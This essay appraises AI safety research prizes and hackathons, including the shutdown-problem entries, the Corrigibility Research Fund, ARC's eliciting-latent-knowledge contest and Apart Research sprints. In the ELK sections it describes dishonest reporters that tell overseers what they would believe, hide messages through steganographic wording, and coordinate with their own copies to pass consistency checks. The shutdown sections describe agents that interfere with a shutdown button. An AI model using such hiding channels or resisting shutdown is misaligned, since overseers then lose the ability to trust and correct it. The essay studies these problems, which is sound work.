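AI Alignment Awards ran two contests and told potential entrants that they needed no experience in AI safety. The first contest was on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. The second was on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional submission but said most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

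*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), published that July, reported that AI Alignment Awards had received 118 submissions and given seven final prizes, worth $61,000 in total, and five smaller prizes of $1,000 each. That is about $560 per submission, not much more than in the early rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, but the contest drew roughly three times as many entries. The comparison can't show that beginners respond better to a named problem, because the field had grown by then and the chance of $100,000 may have attracted people. It does show that a contest with modest payouts could still attract entrants five years after the AI Alignment Prize ran short of them.

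The largest award, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for work on the shutdown problem. Thornley wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Two theorems show, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will prefer to interfere with the button. They assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, a slight improvement to one will always make it choose that one. Thornley proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences instead. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, even if one were slightly improved, and so would have little reason to interfere.

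Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a smaller result of the same kind. We might want an agent to be indifferent to whether it is shut down and, between two actions with the same chance of shutdown, to prefer the one that better serves its goal. Snyder formalised these two requirements and constructed a choice between four actions in which they produce circular preferences, so no coherent agent can always satisfy both.

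Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected Snyder's proof to be a useful tool for analysing other proposals, and Thornley intended to keep working on the problem. Counting the later proposals that state which of Snyder's two conditions they give up would test Soares's forecast. But even heavy use would not show that the contest caused the work, because an idea that its author would have published anyway would be just as useful.

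One award almost certainly went to work that would have happened anyway. Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen shared $6,000 for a paper with Ethan Perez, who took none of the money because he had advised the contest. The paper used language models to write 154 datasets for testing other models, and a share of $6,000 is too little to motivate a project of that size. The contest more plausibly prompted Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa's submission, which the judge Richard Ngo described as rough but possibly promising. Contests like this may also have effects beyond the winning entries. One person who congratulated the winners wrote that taking part had forced them to read more about how complex the alignment problem is.

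### Paying for corrigibility research afterwards

The Corrigibility Research Fund, launched in 2026, awards grants and retroactive prizes. Harms's *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a budget of at least $200,000 for the year from the donor Peter McCluskey, split about evenly between the two. The fund is an explicit attempt to steer the field. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who runs it as a volunteer, believes that nearly all AI safety money goes to testing, controlling and interpreting AI systems, and that very few people work on corrigibility.

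Harms gave out $27,000 in prizes in July and announced another $48,000 on 30 September in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026). Harms said that about two dozen researchers had won across the two rounds. Researchers don't need to apply, because Harms looks for good work on LessWrong and elsewhere and chooses the winners alone. Harms describes the awards as more ad hoc than they should be.

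Harms deliberately passed over some of the best-known thinkers on corrigibility in favour of people who had not yet "made it". Those passed over include Christiano; Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai, who had both won the AI Alignment Prize; and Soares and John Wentworth, who had judged the AI Alignment Awards. This addresses the complaint that prizes go to people with secure positions, since less established researchers are more likely to need the money and therefore to change their plans because of it.

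The prizes can't have caused the work they rewarded. Rubi Hudson finished *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) in October 2025, before the fund existed, and received $14,000 for it in 2026. The paper defines a corrigible goal as one that gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Harms wants prizes to become regular, predictable and large, so that many researchers aim for them year after year. The July and September awards are best seen as advertising for those later prizes.

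Whether the fund works depends on whether researchers believe the money will continue, which was also a weakness of the AI Alignment Prize. Harms has not promised enough for a researcher to plan around. Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in December and says that some later prizes will go to work from previous years if the fund continues, but the fund is not guaranteed to exist beyond this year. A researcher who starts a one-year project now can therefore win a prize only if the work is good enough and the fund still exists when it is finished.

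The fund's grants make the effect of its prizes harder to isolate. According to Harms's *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), more than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and the fund awarded eight grants totalling $132,000. One gave $20,000 to Hudson's new research group. If the group now produces more work on corrigibility, nobody will be able to separate the prize's effect from the grant's. At least two of the other grantees had first contacted Harms after hearing him on a podcast.

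### How a sponsor could find out

The cheapest method is to survey entrants. A sponsor could ask when each person started, how many hours they had spent before hearing of the prize, and what they would have done instead. Christiano's worry about pressure on winners applies here too, so the sponsor should collect the answers before announcing the results and keep them from the judges. It should also try to reach people who considered entering but didn't, since some may have done useful work.

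When the AI Alignment Prize closed, a commenter suggested surveying applicants. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the contest within a month, and other users posted several reminders. A later reader searched Mowshowitz's posts for the write-up and couldn't find it. None of the three sponsors included a survey of entrants in its published results, so the best evidence on whether the prizes produced additional work is still the few comments people chose to leave.

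Comparing winners with near-winners would rely less on self-reports. Entrants just above and just below the line should be similar, so a later difference in how much they publish probably comes from winning. But these contests are very small for this purpose. The AI Alignment Prize had 14 different winners. Suppose that half of 14 near-winners were still working on alignment two years later. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be about √(0.25/14 + 0.25/14), or 19 percentage points, so winning would have to raise the share from 50% to roughly 87% for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison would also miss any effect the contest had on all entrants, because the losers worked for the prize too.

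An outsider could do a similar study of the Corrigibility Research Fund's grants, because Harms published the names of nine applicants who nearly received a grant. For the fund's prizes, it would be better to compare topics, using Jin and colleagues' method to match corrigibility with similar safety topics and see whether it grows faster than they do after July 2026. With only one prize topic, though, growth caused by any other event that drew attention to corrigibility would look like an effect of the fund. A sponsor interested in several neglected topics could avoid this problem by choosing at random which ones get a prize first.

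## How do judging criteria shape what entrants submit?

Paul Christiano decided which ideas were good enough to win the AI Alignment Prize, and its rules gave entrants little guidance on what to submit. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation where Christiano worked, opened a much narrower contest. ARC named one problem, listed the ways known solutions could fail, and promised money for any idea that avoided all of those failures. A year later the funder Open Philanthropy ran a contest in which essays won mainly by changing the judges' minds.

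### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains ARC's problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps. The owner can watch through a camera but doesn't know how to work the traps. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. The AI then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

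Some sequences produce a good video but a bad outcome. For example, a thief might take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the camera would film a picture. In that sense it "knows" the diamond is gone, although the video doesn't show this. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training an AI to report such facts honestly.

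An obvious method is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it still answers truthfully in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would pass this training equally well. The "direct translator" answers with what the predictor knows. The "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. In simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score, and the training does not favour the honest one. Once the thief puts up the picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

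### A prize for surviving every known objection

ARC researchers treat this problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker tries to describe a world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The world only has to be coherent, even if it is unlikely. If the breaker finds one, the builder has to start again.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* made the game the basis for awarding prizes. ARC listed nine unpleasant features that a world might have. For example, honest translation might be extremely complex while simulating a human is easy, and a thief could tamper with the camera so well that no later check would reveal it. An entrant had to propose a strategy that worked even if all nine held, or argue that some were impossible.

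Any proposal that forced the breaker to find a new counterexample would earn $5,000, even if ARC found one straight away. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. It could also pay amounts in between for other useful contributions, such as a new counterexample. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post a counterexample in the comments, and later entrants had to address it too.

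This rule excluded ideas that might have been useful. In the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in concepts that people understand. Another replied that this might work in practice but wasn't what ARC wanted, because a developer who skipped the requirement could end up with a better predictor. ARC wanted a method that added little to the cost of training and worked in the worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one idea would work in 95 of 100 plausible futures but is defeated by a published counterexample, while another would work in only five but can be defeated only by a new counterexample. Under the rule, only the second idea was guaranteed a prize, of $5,000.

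### From useful answers to secret codes

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the entries into families and gives the counterexample that defeats each family. The most popular prizewinning family shows how the rule led entrants to work on worst-case theory.

Some entrants to ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. If two situations look the same on camera, a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, gives the same answers about both, whereas a direct translator, which reports what the predictor knows, gives different ones. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing a random world that fits the video. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only an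 honourable mention, worth $1,000.

Many entrants therefore proposed rewarding useful answers instead. They would train a second AI to use the reporter's answers for a task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when the second AI did well. An honest description of the vault should help the second AI much more than simple random answers would.

ARC's counterexample was steganography, hiding a message in something that looks innocent. The reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of wording or its answers to questions that people cannot check. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no questions that people cannot check, and the true answer to each has a 90% chance of being "no". By the standard measure of information, each honest answer carries about 0.47 bits, so 100 of them carry about 47 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth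 and uses each answer as a signal can send 100 bits. The second AI would learn more from the dishonest reporter, and the training would reward that reporter. ARC thought reporters would almost always have such channels, so entries that failed in this way also got $1,000.

Entrants made two main repairs. They removed the reporter's freedom to choose its words, for example by allowing only short answers, and they required its answers to be consistent with each other, so that it could no longer make up each one separately.

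To break the repaired version, ARC had to make a more pessimistic assumption, that the reporter could construct a complete world that fits the video and passes every consistency check. The reporter could then encode its message in its choice of world. For example, it could vary the details of the dark side of the moon, because nothing in the vault depends on them. Banning irrelevant questions would not be enough, because the video also leaves open whether somebody has tampered with the camera, which is what the owner most needs to know. ARC wasn't sure that any AI could compute such a code efficiently. Because the counterexample needed this extra assumption, proposals that reached this stage won prizes.

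Whether an idea won $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended on how much ARC had to assume in order to break it. The contest did not require experiments, unlike the Inverse Scaling Prize, which asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse. An entrant with a few weeks to spare therefore had more reason to add defences against hypothetical codes than to check whether real models used such codes.

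The same was true of the largest award, $20,000, which went to Sam Marks for proposing to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly between almost identical cases. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. Eventually the screen would go up between two frames of the video, and the human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" even though the attempt was almost identical to the one before. ARC replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and it did not need to show that any predictor does so. Inserting the word "not" would then be a tiny internal change that reversed the meaning, and the honest reporter would be the one whose answers jumped.

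### What entrants sent in

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000, and nobody won the $50,000. The rule probably helped attract so many entries, because it let people submit a single move in a game instead of a solution to the problem. One researcher reported spending about five hours with the ELK report, then an hour producing a proposal and a counterexample to it. The comparable estimate for the AI Alignment Prize was a month.

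The number, quality and similarity of the entries surprised the organisers. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Six approaches won prizes. The list of winners credits individuals or teams 29 times, 16 of them for making the reporter useful to another AI.

The contest's instructions may explain some of this convergence. All entrants started from the same report, which contained several examples of moves and counter-moves for them to continue. ARC also told them that better training data probably wouldn't be enough, that a solution would need to reward or penalise something about the model's internal structure, and that it would hold other approaches to a higher standard. Most of the winning ideas rely on the predictor's internals, but ARC chose the winners, so they are weak evidence about what people would have submitted without this guidance. The similarity among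 all the entries is better evidence, although the problem itself may leave only a few natural approaches. A sponsor could test this by giving half the entrants the problem without the worked examples.

The rule was also less objective than it looks. The Alignment Research Center admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the 30 proposals submitted before 14 January earned $70,000, about $2,300 each on average, and the other 167 earned $204,000, about $1,200 each. Later entrants had more counterexamples to overcome and may have included more beginners, so the change in standards may not be the main reason for the drop in average prize.

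ARC's taste also influenced which counterexamples mattered. One reader pointed out that a very capable AI might pass the consistency checks by leaving hints for other copies of itself. An organiser agreed that this could defeat every proposal in the report, but said that a proposal with no other flaw would definitely win $50,000. The organiser said that choosing which counterexamples to tackle first was partly an aesthetic judgement. Entrants couldn't have worked out ARC's preferences from the idea of a worst case alone, but they could ask, because ARC invited rough outlines and promised to say whether they were likely to qualify.

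A rule that gets stricter as other people enter gives entrants a reason to hurry. ARC at first said it might close the contest before the end of January, and one reader was reluctant to start for fear of finishing too late. It later set a deadline of 15 February. Entrants also had a reason to keep their ideas private, since a published idea might attract a counterexample that everyone else would then have to address.

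At least one prize winner asked to share the money with someone who had helped. ARC had given four people retroactive prizes, totaling $11,000, for proposals they made before the contest. One of them explained under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that a comment by Scott Viteri had roughly doubled the chance of having the winning idea, and so asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money. That share is based on the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment would add nothing if it came first and half the value if it came second, for an average of a quarter. Viteri won a separate $10,000 prize in the contest's first round.

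### Was the worst case the right target?

One entrant later reviewed the ELK report and was not convinced by ARC's reasons for rejecting a proposal because of one counterexample. The reviewer found it more natural to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of disaster. The reviewer also wanted ARC to consider worlds of medium difficulty, and to say what it would do if powerful AI were two years away and the worst case remained unsolved.

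Christiano and colleagues had given two main reasons for focusing on the worst case. First, a method that works on AI systems of human ability may fail soon after they surpass that level, perhaps without much warning, and researchers might not have time to find another. Second, the worst case may be easier to work on. Researchers can test an idea against a simple imaginary world in an afternoon, whereas a test on a realistic system might take months or might not yet be possible. They also answered the complaint that their imaginary worlds are too simple, arguing that if a predictor could possibly work as they describe, a solution has to cope with it.

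The second reason suits a contest because two judges can usually agree that a specific counterexample defeats a proposal, while they might disagree widely about whether the proposal cuts the risk by 2% or 20%. But the rule gives no credit for partial improvements, which the field also needs because it may not have time for a complete solution. ARC itself warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

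The reviewer credited the contest with giving the field a common language and a concrete problem. In January and February 2022, ELK was one of the main topics among AI safety people in Berkeley, who discussed training strategies over meals and held weekend retreats on it. Many junior researchers used it to find out whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, who stayed to train in AI safety and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500.

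The reviewer also accepted that ELK might have reduced independent thinking about alignment. Newcomers asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem and what would remain if somebody solved it. These observations come from one person in one city, who benefited from the contest. But they fit ARC's finding that entrants converged, and they suggest that a single well-explained problem can occupy much of a small community for two months. Whether that was good depends on what the newcomers would otherwise have worked on, which nobody asked them.

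ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, so it could reasonably count the contest as a success even if no proposal was useful. An ARC board member, encouraging people to enter, described the contest as mostly a way to find potential employees. One winner told ARC that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

### Paying for a changed mind

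Entrants to the ELK contest knew which objections they had to answer. Open Philanthropy (2023) gave entrants to its AI Worldviews Contest a less definite target. It offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000, for essays on either of two questions. One was how likely it is that somebody will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, by 2043. The other was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, if somebody develops one by 2070.

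The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, were to give 67% of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and 33% to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The organisers kept the panel anonymous so that entrants wouldn't write for one person. But entrants could still write for the panel as a whole, because the organisers published the range of the judges' estimates, about 10% to 45% for the first question and 5% to 50% for the second, and said that Open Philanthropy's published research broadly represented the panel's views.

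Under such a rule, an entrant should address a claim the judges already half believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge would put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if an argument were sound and at 30% if it were not. If an essay presents evidence that multiplies the odds of the argument being sound by four, the change in the judge's risk estimate depends on how likely the judge already thought the argument was to be sound.

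| Belief that the argument is sound, before | After | Estimated risk, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 80% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 7.5 points |
| 98% | 99.5% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.4 points |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, but the undecided judge's view shifts more than five times as much as that of the judge who found the argument strange. This kind of contest therefore underpays unfamiliar ideas, which a funder is least likely to find on its own.

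When the contest opened, a critic raised the related worry that a panel drawn from one organisation would probably confirm what it already thought, because people with similar views tend to reinforce each other. The critic argued that outside experts should join the panel. An organiser shared some of this concern, expecting most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff and fearing that the judges might miss an excellent point if it came in an unfamiliar style. But the contest was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to judge whether an essay had done that.

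Both sides have a point, because they disagree about what the contest was for. A funder needs its own staff as judges if it wants to know which arguments persuade them, but it would learn more about which arguments are right from a mixed panel, particularly if its staff share a blind spot.

### Did entrants write for the judges?

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries. Several of the six winning entries gave reasons to worry less about AI, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Some readers took this as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried, and one was upset that this would happen at such a critical time.

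An organiser replied that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much overall. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's position, so the winners were naturally more sceptical about the risk. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that gave two-thirds of the weight to changing judges' beliefs, unless all 135 essays had little effect. Schukraft adds that the judges sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. The panel seems to have rewarded good opposing arguments as well as essays that changed its views, so an entrant who took the percentages literally would have misjudged what the panel wanted.

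*Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* makes a similar point about an earlier contest for critiques of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. That contest also asked judges how much an entry had changed their minds. According to the critique, people don't read such guidelines literally and aren't meant to.

There is little direct evidence that entrants wrote for the judges. At least one winner can't have used the published estimates, because the list of entries under *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* dates the winner's essay on deceptive alignment to 21 February 2023, more than two weeks before the formal announcement. Open Philanthropy had said the previous year that a contest was coming, and it hoped to attract work begun for a larger competition run by the now-defunct Future Fund. So some entrants had probably chosen their arguments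 before they saw the criteria. A better test would compare essays started before and after the announcement, to see whether the later ones stay closer to Open Philanthropy's published views.

The rules could also favour short essays over long pieces of original research. There was no word limit, but the organisers warned that they would find it harder to engage with anything over about 5,000 words. Open Philanthropy made its largest award, $75,000, outside the contest. It went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a write-up of a tournament in which forecasters and experts debated existential risks. The tournament had ended in October 2022, before the contest opened, and Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

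Schukraft warned that a different panel might reasonably have picked other winners, and asked researchers not to treat the winning essays as a guide to the research directions that Open Philanthropy found most promising. Researchers who hope for a grant may find that advice hard to follow, because a $50,000 prize for an essay is better evidence of a major funder's preferences than most applicants get.

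### ELK since the prize

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either in solving the problem or in understanding why it is hard. Some of the contest's winners kept working on it for at least a short time. A forum index of posts on *Eliciting latent knowledge* includes two from April 2022, one by Sam Marks and one by a user called Hoagy (presumably the prizewinner Hoagy Cunningham) on taking notes without hidden messages.

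The ELK contest seems to have had little effect on the research of its sponsor, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose plan is not among the six approaches that won prizes. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out that plan, which is to explain why a predictor normally expects the diamond to stay on camera. If the usual explanation didn't cover a new prediction, that could be a warning of tampering. ARC then had to say what counts as an explanation, and it made a related mathematical question central to its approach. The contest may have had more effect on who did the research. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, presented ARC's work on failures too rare to find by random testing. Hilton had won $10,000 in the first round of the contest and shared another $5,000, but might have joined ARC anyway.

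In June 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explained more clearly why the problem is hard. It proved that no training method that gives feedback only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't base feedback on whether the sun was shining. An honest AI and one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept can earn identical marks throughout training, so a method that uses only the marks can't distinguish them.

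The theorem supports ARC's advice to entrants in 2022 that they would probably have to look inside the model. It doesn't rule out the winning proposals that did so, or the possibility that training on behaviour works most of the time. Experimenters have concentrated on what works with existing models, which the contest's rule gave people little reason to study. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored language models as test cases for extracting hidden knowledge, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) is about reading knowledge that a model will not reveal. ELK is still unsolved in the worst case that ARC described.

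ARC's next contest, in 2026, used a numerical score instead of a breaker. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that entrants write a program to estimate the average output of a small, randomly generated neural network within a fixed budget of computation, and the program with the smallest error wins. ARC was pleased that it could now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a score, and described its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its agenda. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the prize pool at more than $150,000. Teams could submit up to 50 entries a day, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026), so they no longer had to guess what a judge would think of each one.

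A program can score well through tuned constants, which would teach the Alignment Research Center (ARC) very little. ARC therefore set aside two further prizes, of $10,000 and $20,000, for the method that most improved its understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) state that the award is at ARC's discretion and that ARC is less interested in fine-tuned constants or AI-written code that nobody can decipher. Entrants still have to satisfy a judge's taste, but ARC has told them a good deal about what it wants.

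## What kind of safety research comes out of hackathons?

Hackathon teams have a weekend to work, and many of them form on the first evening, whereas entrants to ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge had weeks to work on a proposal. Apart Research, the main organiser of AI safety hackathons, describes its sprints as "fast-paced pilot experimentation" in *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*. That is a fair standard to judge them by, since a pilot should show whether a question deserves more work but doesn't have to settle it.

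### From a theme to a fellowship

A sprint starts with a theme that Apart Research chooses or a partner commissions. *Apart Sprints* lists six themes for the half-year to April 2026: forecasting, defensive technology, manipulation, technical governance, biosecurity and AI control (keeping AI systems safe to use even if they try to misbehave). The organisers then publish reading, project ideas and starter code, which they aim to make easy enough for a beginner to run with two commands and then adapt.

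Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, an invitation to a sprint held in June 2026, describes what participants do. They form teams, choose a track, narrow it to a specific problem, and produce a tool, an evaluation, a policy analysis or other research. By the end of the weekend they submit a PDF report, which judges from AI safety organisations, universities and policy institutions review.

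Some judges are more generous than others, which matters if each judge reads only some of the reports. At a sprint on safety start-ups, described in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, the organisers picked winners with a statistical model that adjusted for this, so a nine from a generous judge counted for less than a nine from a strict one.

The prizes are small. A governance sprint in January 2026 offered $2,000 across five tracks, according to Apart Research, along with a fast track to job interviews and fellowships. The best teams from a sprint can enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. They can then enter a Fellowship of four to six months, which aims to produce a published paper. Apart Research says it deliberately lets most people go after the weekend.

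### How many reports become papers

The most consistent set of totals dates from mid-2025, when Apart Research had run 42 sprints. Apart's *From Idea to Impact* gives the number of reports, and a fundraising appeal by Apart gives the other figures.

| Stage | Total by mid-2025 | Number for each paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint participants | over 3,500 | about 160 |
| Reports submitted | 485 | 22 |
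| Fellows | 105 | 5 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 1 |

The ratio of about one paper for every 22 reports is only a rough estimate of how many weekend projects become papers. Some papers may have begun in the Fellowship rather than at a sprint, and reports from early 2025 had had little time to become papers. Later totals don't give a better estimate. By early 2026 Apart reported more than 6,000 participants but still 22 papers, even though its November 2025 appeal had mentioned several new ones. Apart now reports 1,700 projects, three and a half times the mid-2025 total, so dividing the old number of papers by this figure would make the sprints look much less productive than they probably are.

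The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, commissioned a sprint to gather material for a report on the risks of many AI agents acting together. More than 150 people signed up and submitted 21 projects. According to Apart Research, these led to two contributions to the foundation's report and two workshop papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept less finished work than the main conference does.

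Most of the cost of turning a hackathon project into a paper comes after the hackathon. In November 2025, Apart Research estimated that a new hackathon for 300 or more people cost about $12,500, or roughly $40 per person. Supporting one person through the Studio and the Fellowship cost about $6,000. Apart's founder has also said that its staff spend most of their time on its research programmes, not on hackathons. A paper that began at a hackathon is therefore mainly the product of months of mentoring, which a grant could have funded without a contest.

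### The METR hackathon

In March 2024, Apart Research ran a hackathon with METR, a research group that tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. METR needed test tasks, such as setting up a server whose traffic nobody can trace. Apart's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* explains that METR would pay separately for ideas, written specifications and working implementations.

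| Stage | Payment for good work | Expected work | Number produced | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | $20 | not stated | 230 | |
| Specification | $200 | 2–6 hours | 108 | 47% |
| Implementation | up to $4,500 for a 10-hour task | 6–12 hours, plus testing | 28 | 26% |

The figure of 108 is the least certain, because Apart's own page gives only the numbers of ideas and implementations. By those numbers, there were about 12% as many working implementations as proposed tasks. The share of the weekend's own ideas that were implemented may be lower, since participants could also implement ideas from METR's existing database.

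The obstacle seems more likely to have been time than money. A specification paid between $33 and $100 an hour, while someone who spent 12 hours implementing a ten-hour task could earn $375 an hour before sharing the payment with a tester. But METR wanted a person to work through each task from beginning to end, using the exact materials the AI would get. For a ten-hour task, that alone would take up a fifth of a 48-hour event. The format therefore favoured short tasks even though the payment formula rewarded long ones, and Apart advised entrants to keep things simple.

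Apart later described the event as outsourcing the creation of "hundreds of Tasks" for METR. The event did produce hundreds of task ideas. The 28 implementations could also amount to hundreds of tasks if each contained many variants, which METR's format allowed.

One participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, also joined METR's technical staff, which Apart attributes largely to the hackathon. They then worked on an Apart project that won an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, another leading conference.

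### Who takes part

The June 2026 hackathon had physical hubs in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The fullest account of one hub is *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026). Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, received 179 applications for about 40 places and accepted around 60 people, expecting some to drop out. Of the 33 who came, 25 submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research before. The hub produced 11 reports for about $3,430, or $310 each, not counting the prizes, the judging or Gelves's unpaid time.

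Bogotá's teams won two of the six main prizes, and none of the other 16 hub cities had a winner. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects scored in the top fifth of all 216 submissions, when about two would be expected by chance. To choose the hub's participants, Gelves asked each applicant what problem they would work on and how they would begin, and gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety. These newcomers to research were therefore not a random sample of applicants.

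AI Safety México, which ran the hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, reached people with less background. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended. Only a handful had any previous exposure to the field, and none had published in it. They submitted 19 projects, of which one ranked in the top fifth and four in the top half. If the projects had been average, about four would have ranked in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. This suggests that experience did matter, though the organisers called the results notable and concluded that it mattered less than they had expected. The two countries' hubs also had different mentors and speakers, which may explain part of the gap.

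Apart divided the six winning places by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams took all three Latin American places. A regional winner did not have to be among the six best entries overall, and the only project from Da Nang, Vietnam, ranked in the top 5% but won nothing. Still, the regional split was close to what the scores alone would have given. Of the 30 hub projects in the top fifth, 14 came from Latin America, ten from Asia-Pacific and six from Africa. Dividing six prizes in those proportions would give the regions 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2 prizes.

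### What the surveys can show

Sixteen people from the Bogotá hub answered Apart's survey after the event. All were satisfied, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety, and nine said they were continuing their project or starting related work. Gelves advises taking the career answers "with a pinch of salt".

Seventeen of the 33 people who came didn't answer. If none of them continued, the share who continued is nine out of 33, or 27%. If all of them did, it is 79%. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because people who left early or disliked the weekend had less reason to fill in a form.

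People also report their plans soon after an exciting event. Apart said in an early appeal that participants rated themselves 9.15 percentage points more likely to work on AI safety after a sprint. Across all 3,500 participants, that would mean about 320 additional people in the field. By mid-2025 Apart had counted 26 job placements. That count is too low, because Apart tracked local participants poorly and some people need years to change career. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that many of the reported changes of plan were not carried out.

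Sponsors can collect better evidence cheaply. Gelves's hub had roughly three times as many applicants as it could accept. An organiser in that position could set aside the strongest candidates, choose among the rest by lottery and contact everyone a year later. Comparing those the lottery admitted with those it turned away would show whether the weekend changed anyone's career.

### What fits into 48 hours

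Apart Research's December 2022 hackathon on testing AI shows what judges reward when time is short. Thirty-four people submitted 11 entries, and Apart published the judges' comments on the four winners and an honourable mention.

| What the team did | Type of work | What the judges said about taking it further |
|---|---|---|
| Applied a published method for reading a model's hidden knowledge to clear and ambiguous moral cases | Small evaluation | It could lead to a benchmark |
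| Tracked how well a model predicts different groups of words during training | Tool with a demonstration | It could become a testing suite |
| Looked for tasks on which larger versions of GPT-3 do worse | Small evaluation | They wanted to see whether the results generalise |
| Rebuilt known "trojans", hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and tried to detect them | Replication and small benchmark | No specific suggestion |
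| Measured how quickly a model gets worse when trained on wrong answers (honourable mention) | Proposed benchmark | It is probably hard to extend to new tasks |

The theme was testing, so the large number of evaluations isn't surprising and doesn't show that a weekend is too short for theory. The teams' reuse of earlier work is more informative. Four of the five started from a published method, an existing model or existing test questions. Four of the five comments also concern further development or wider testing, which take the longest.

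Participants in a 48-hour hackathon have little time to check whether a measurement means what it seems to mean. A reader pointed out that the honourable mention treats slow learning as resistance to bad data. A model that always answered "42" would never learn anything wrong, so it would get the best possible score. The reader suggested training a model on good and bad examples separately and comparing how much it learns from each. The judges didn't mention this flaw in their published comment.

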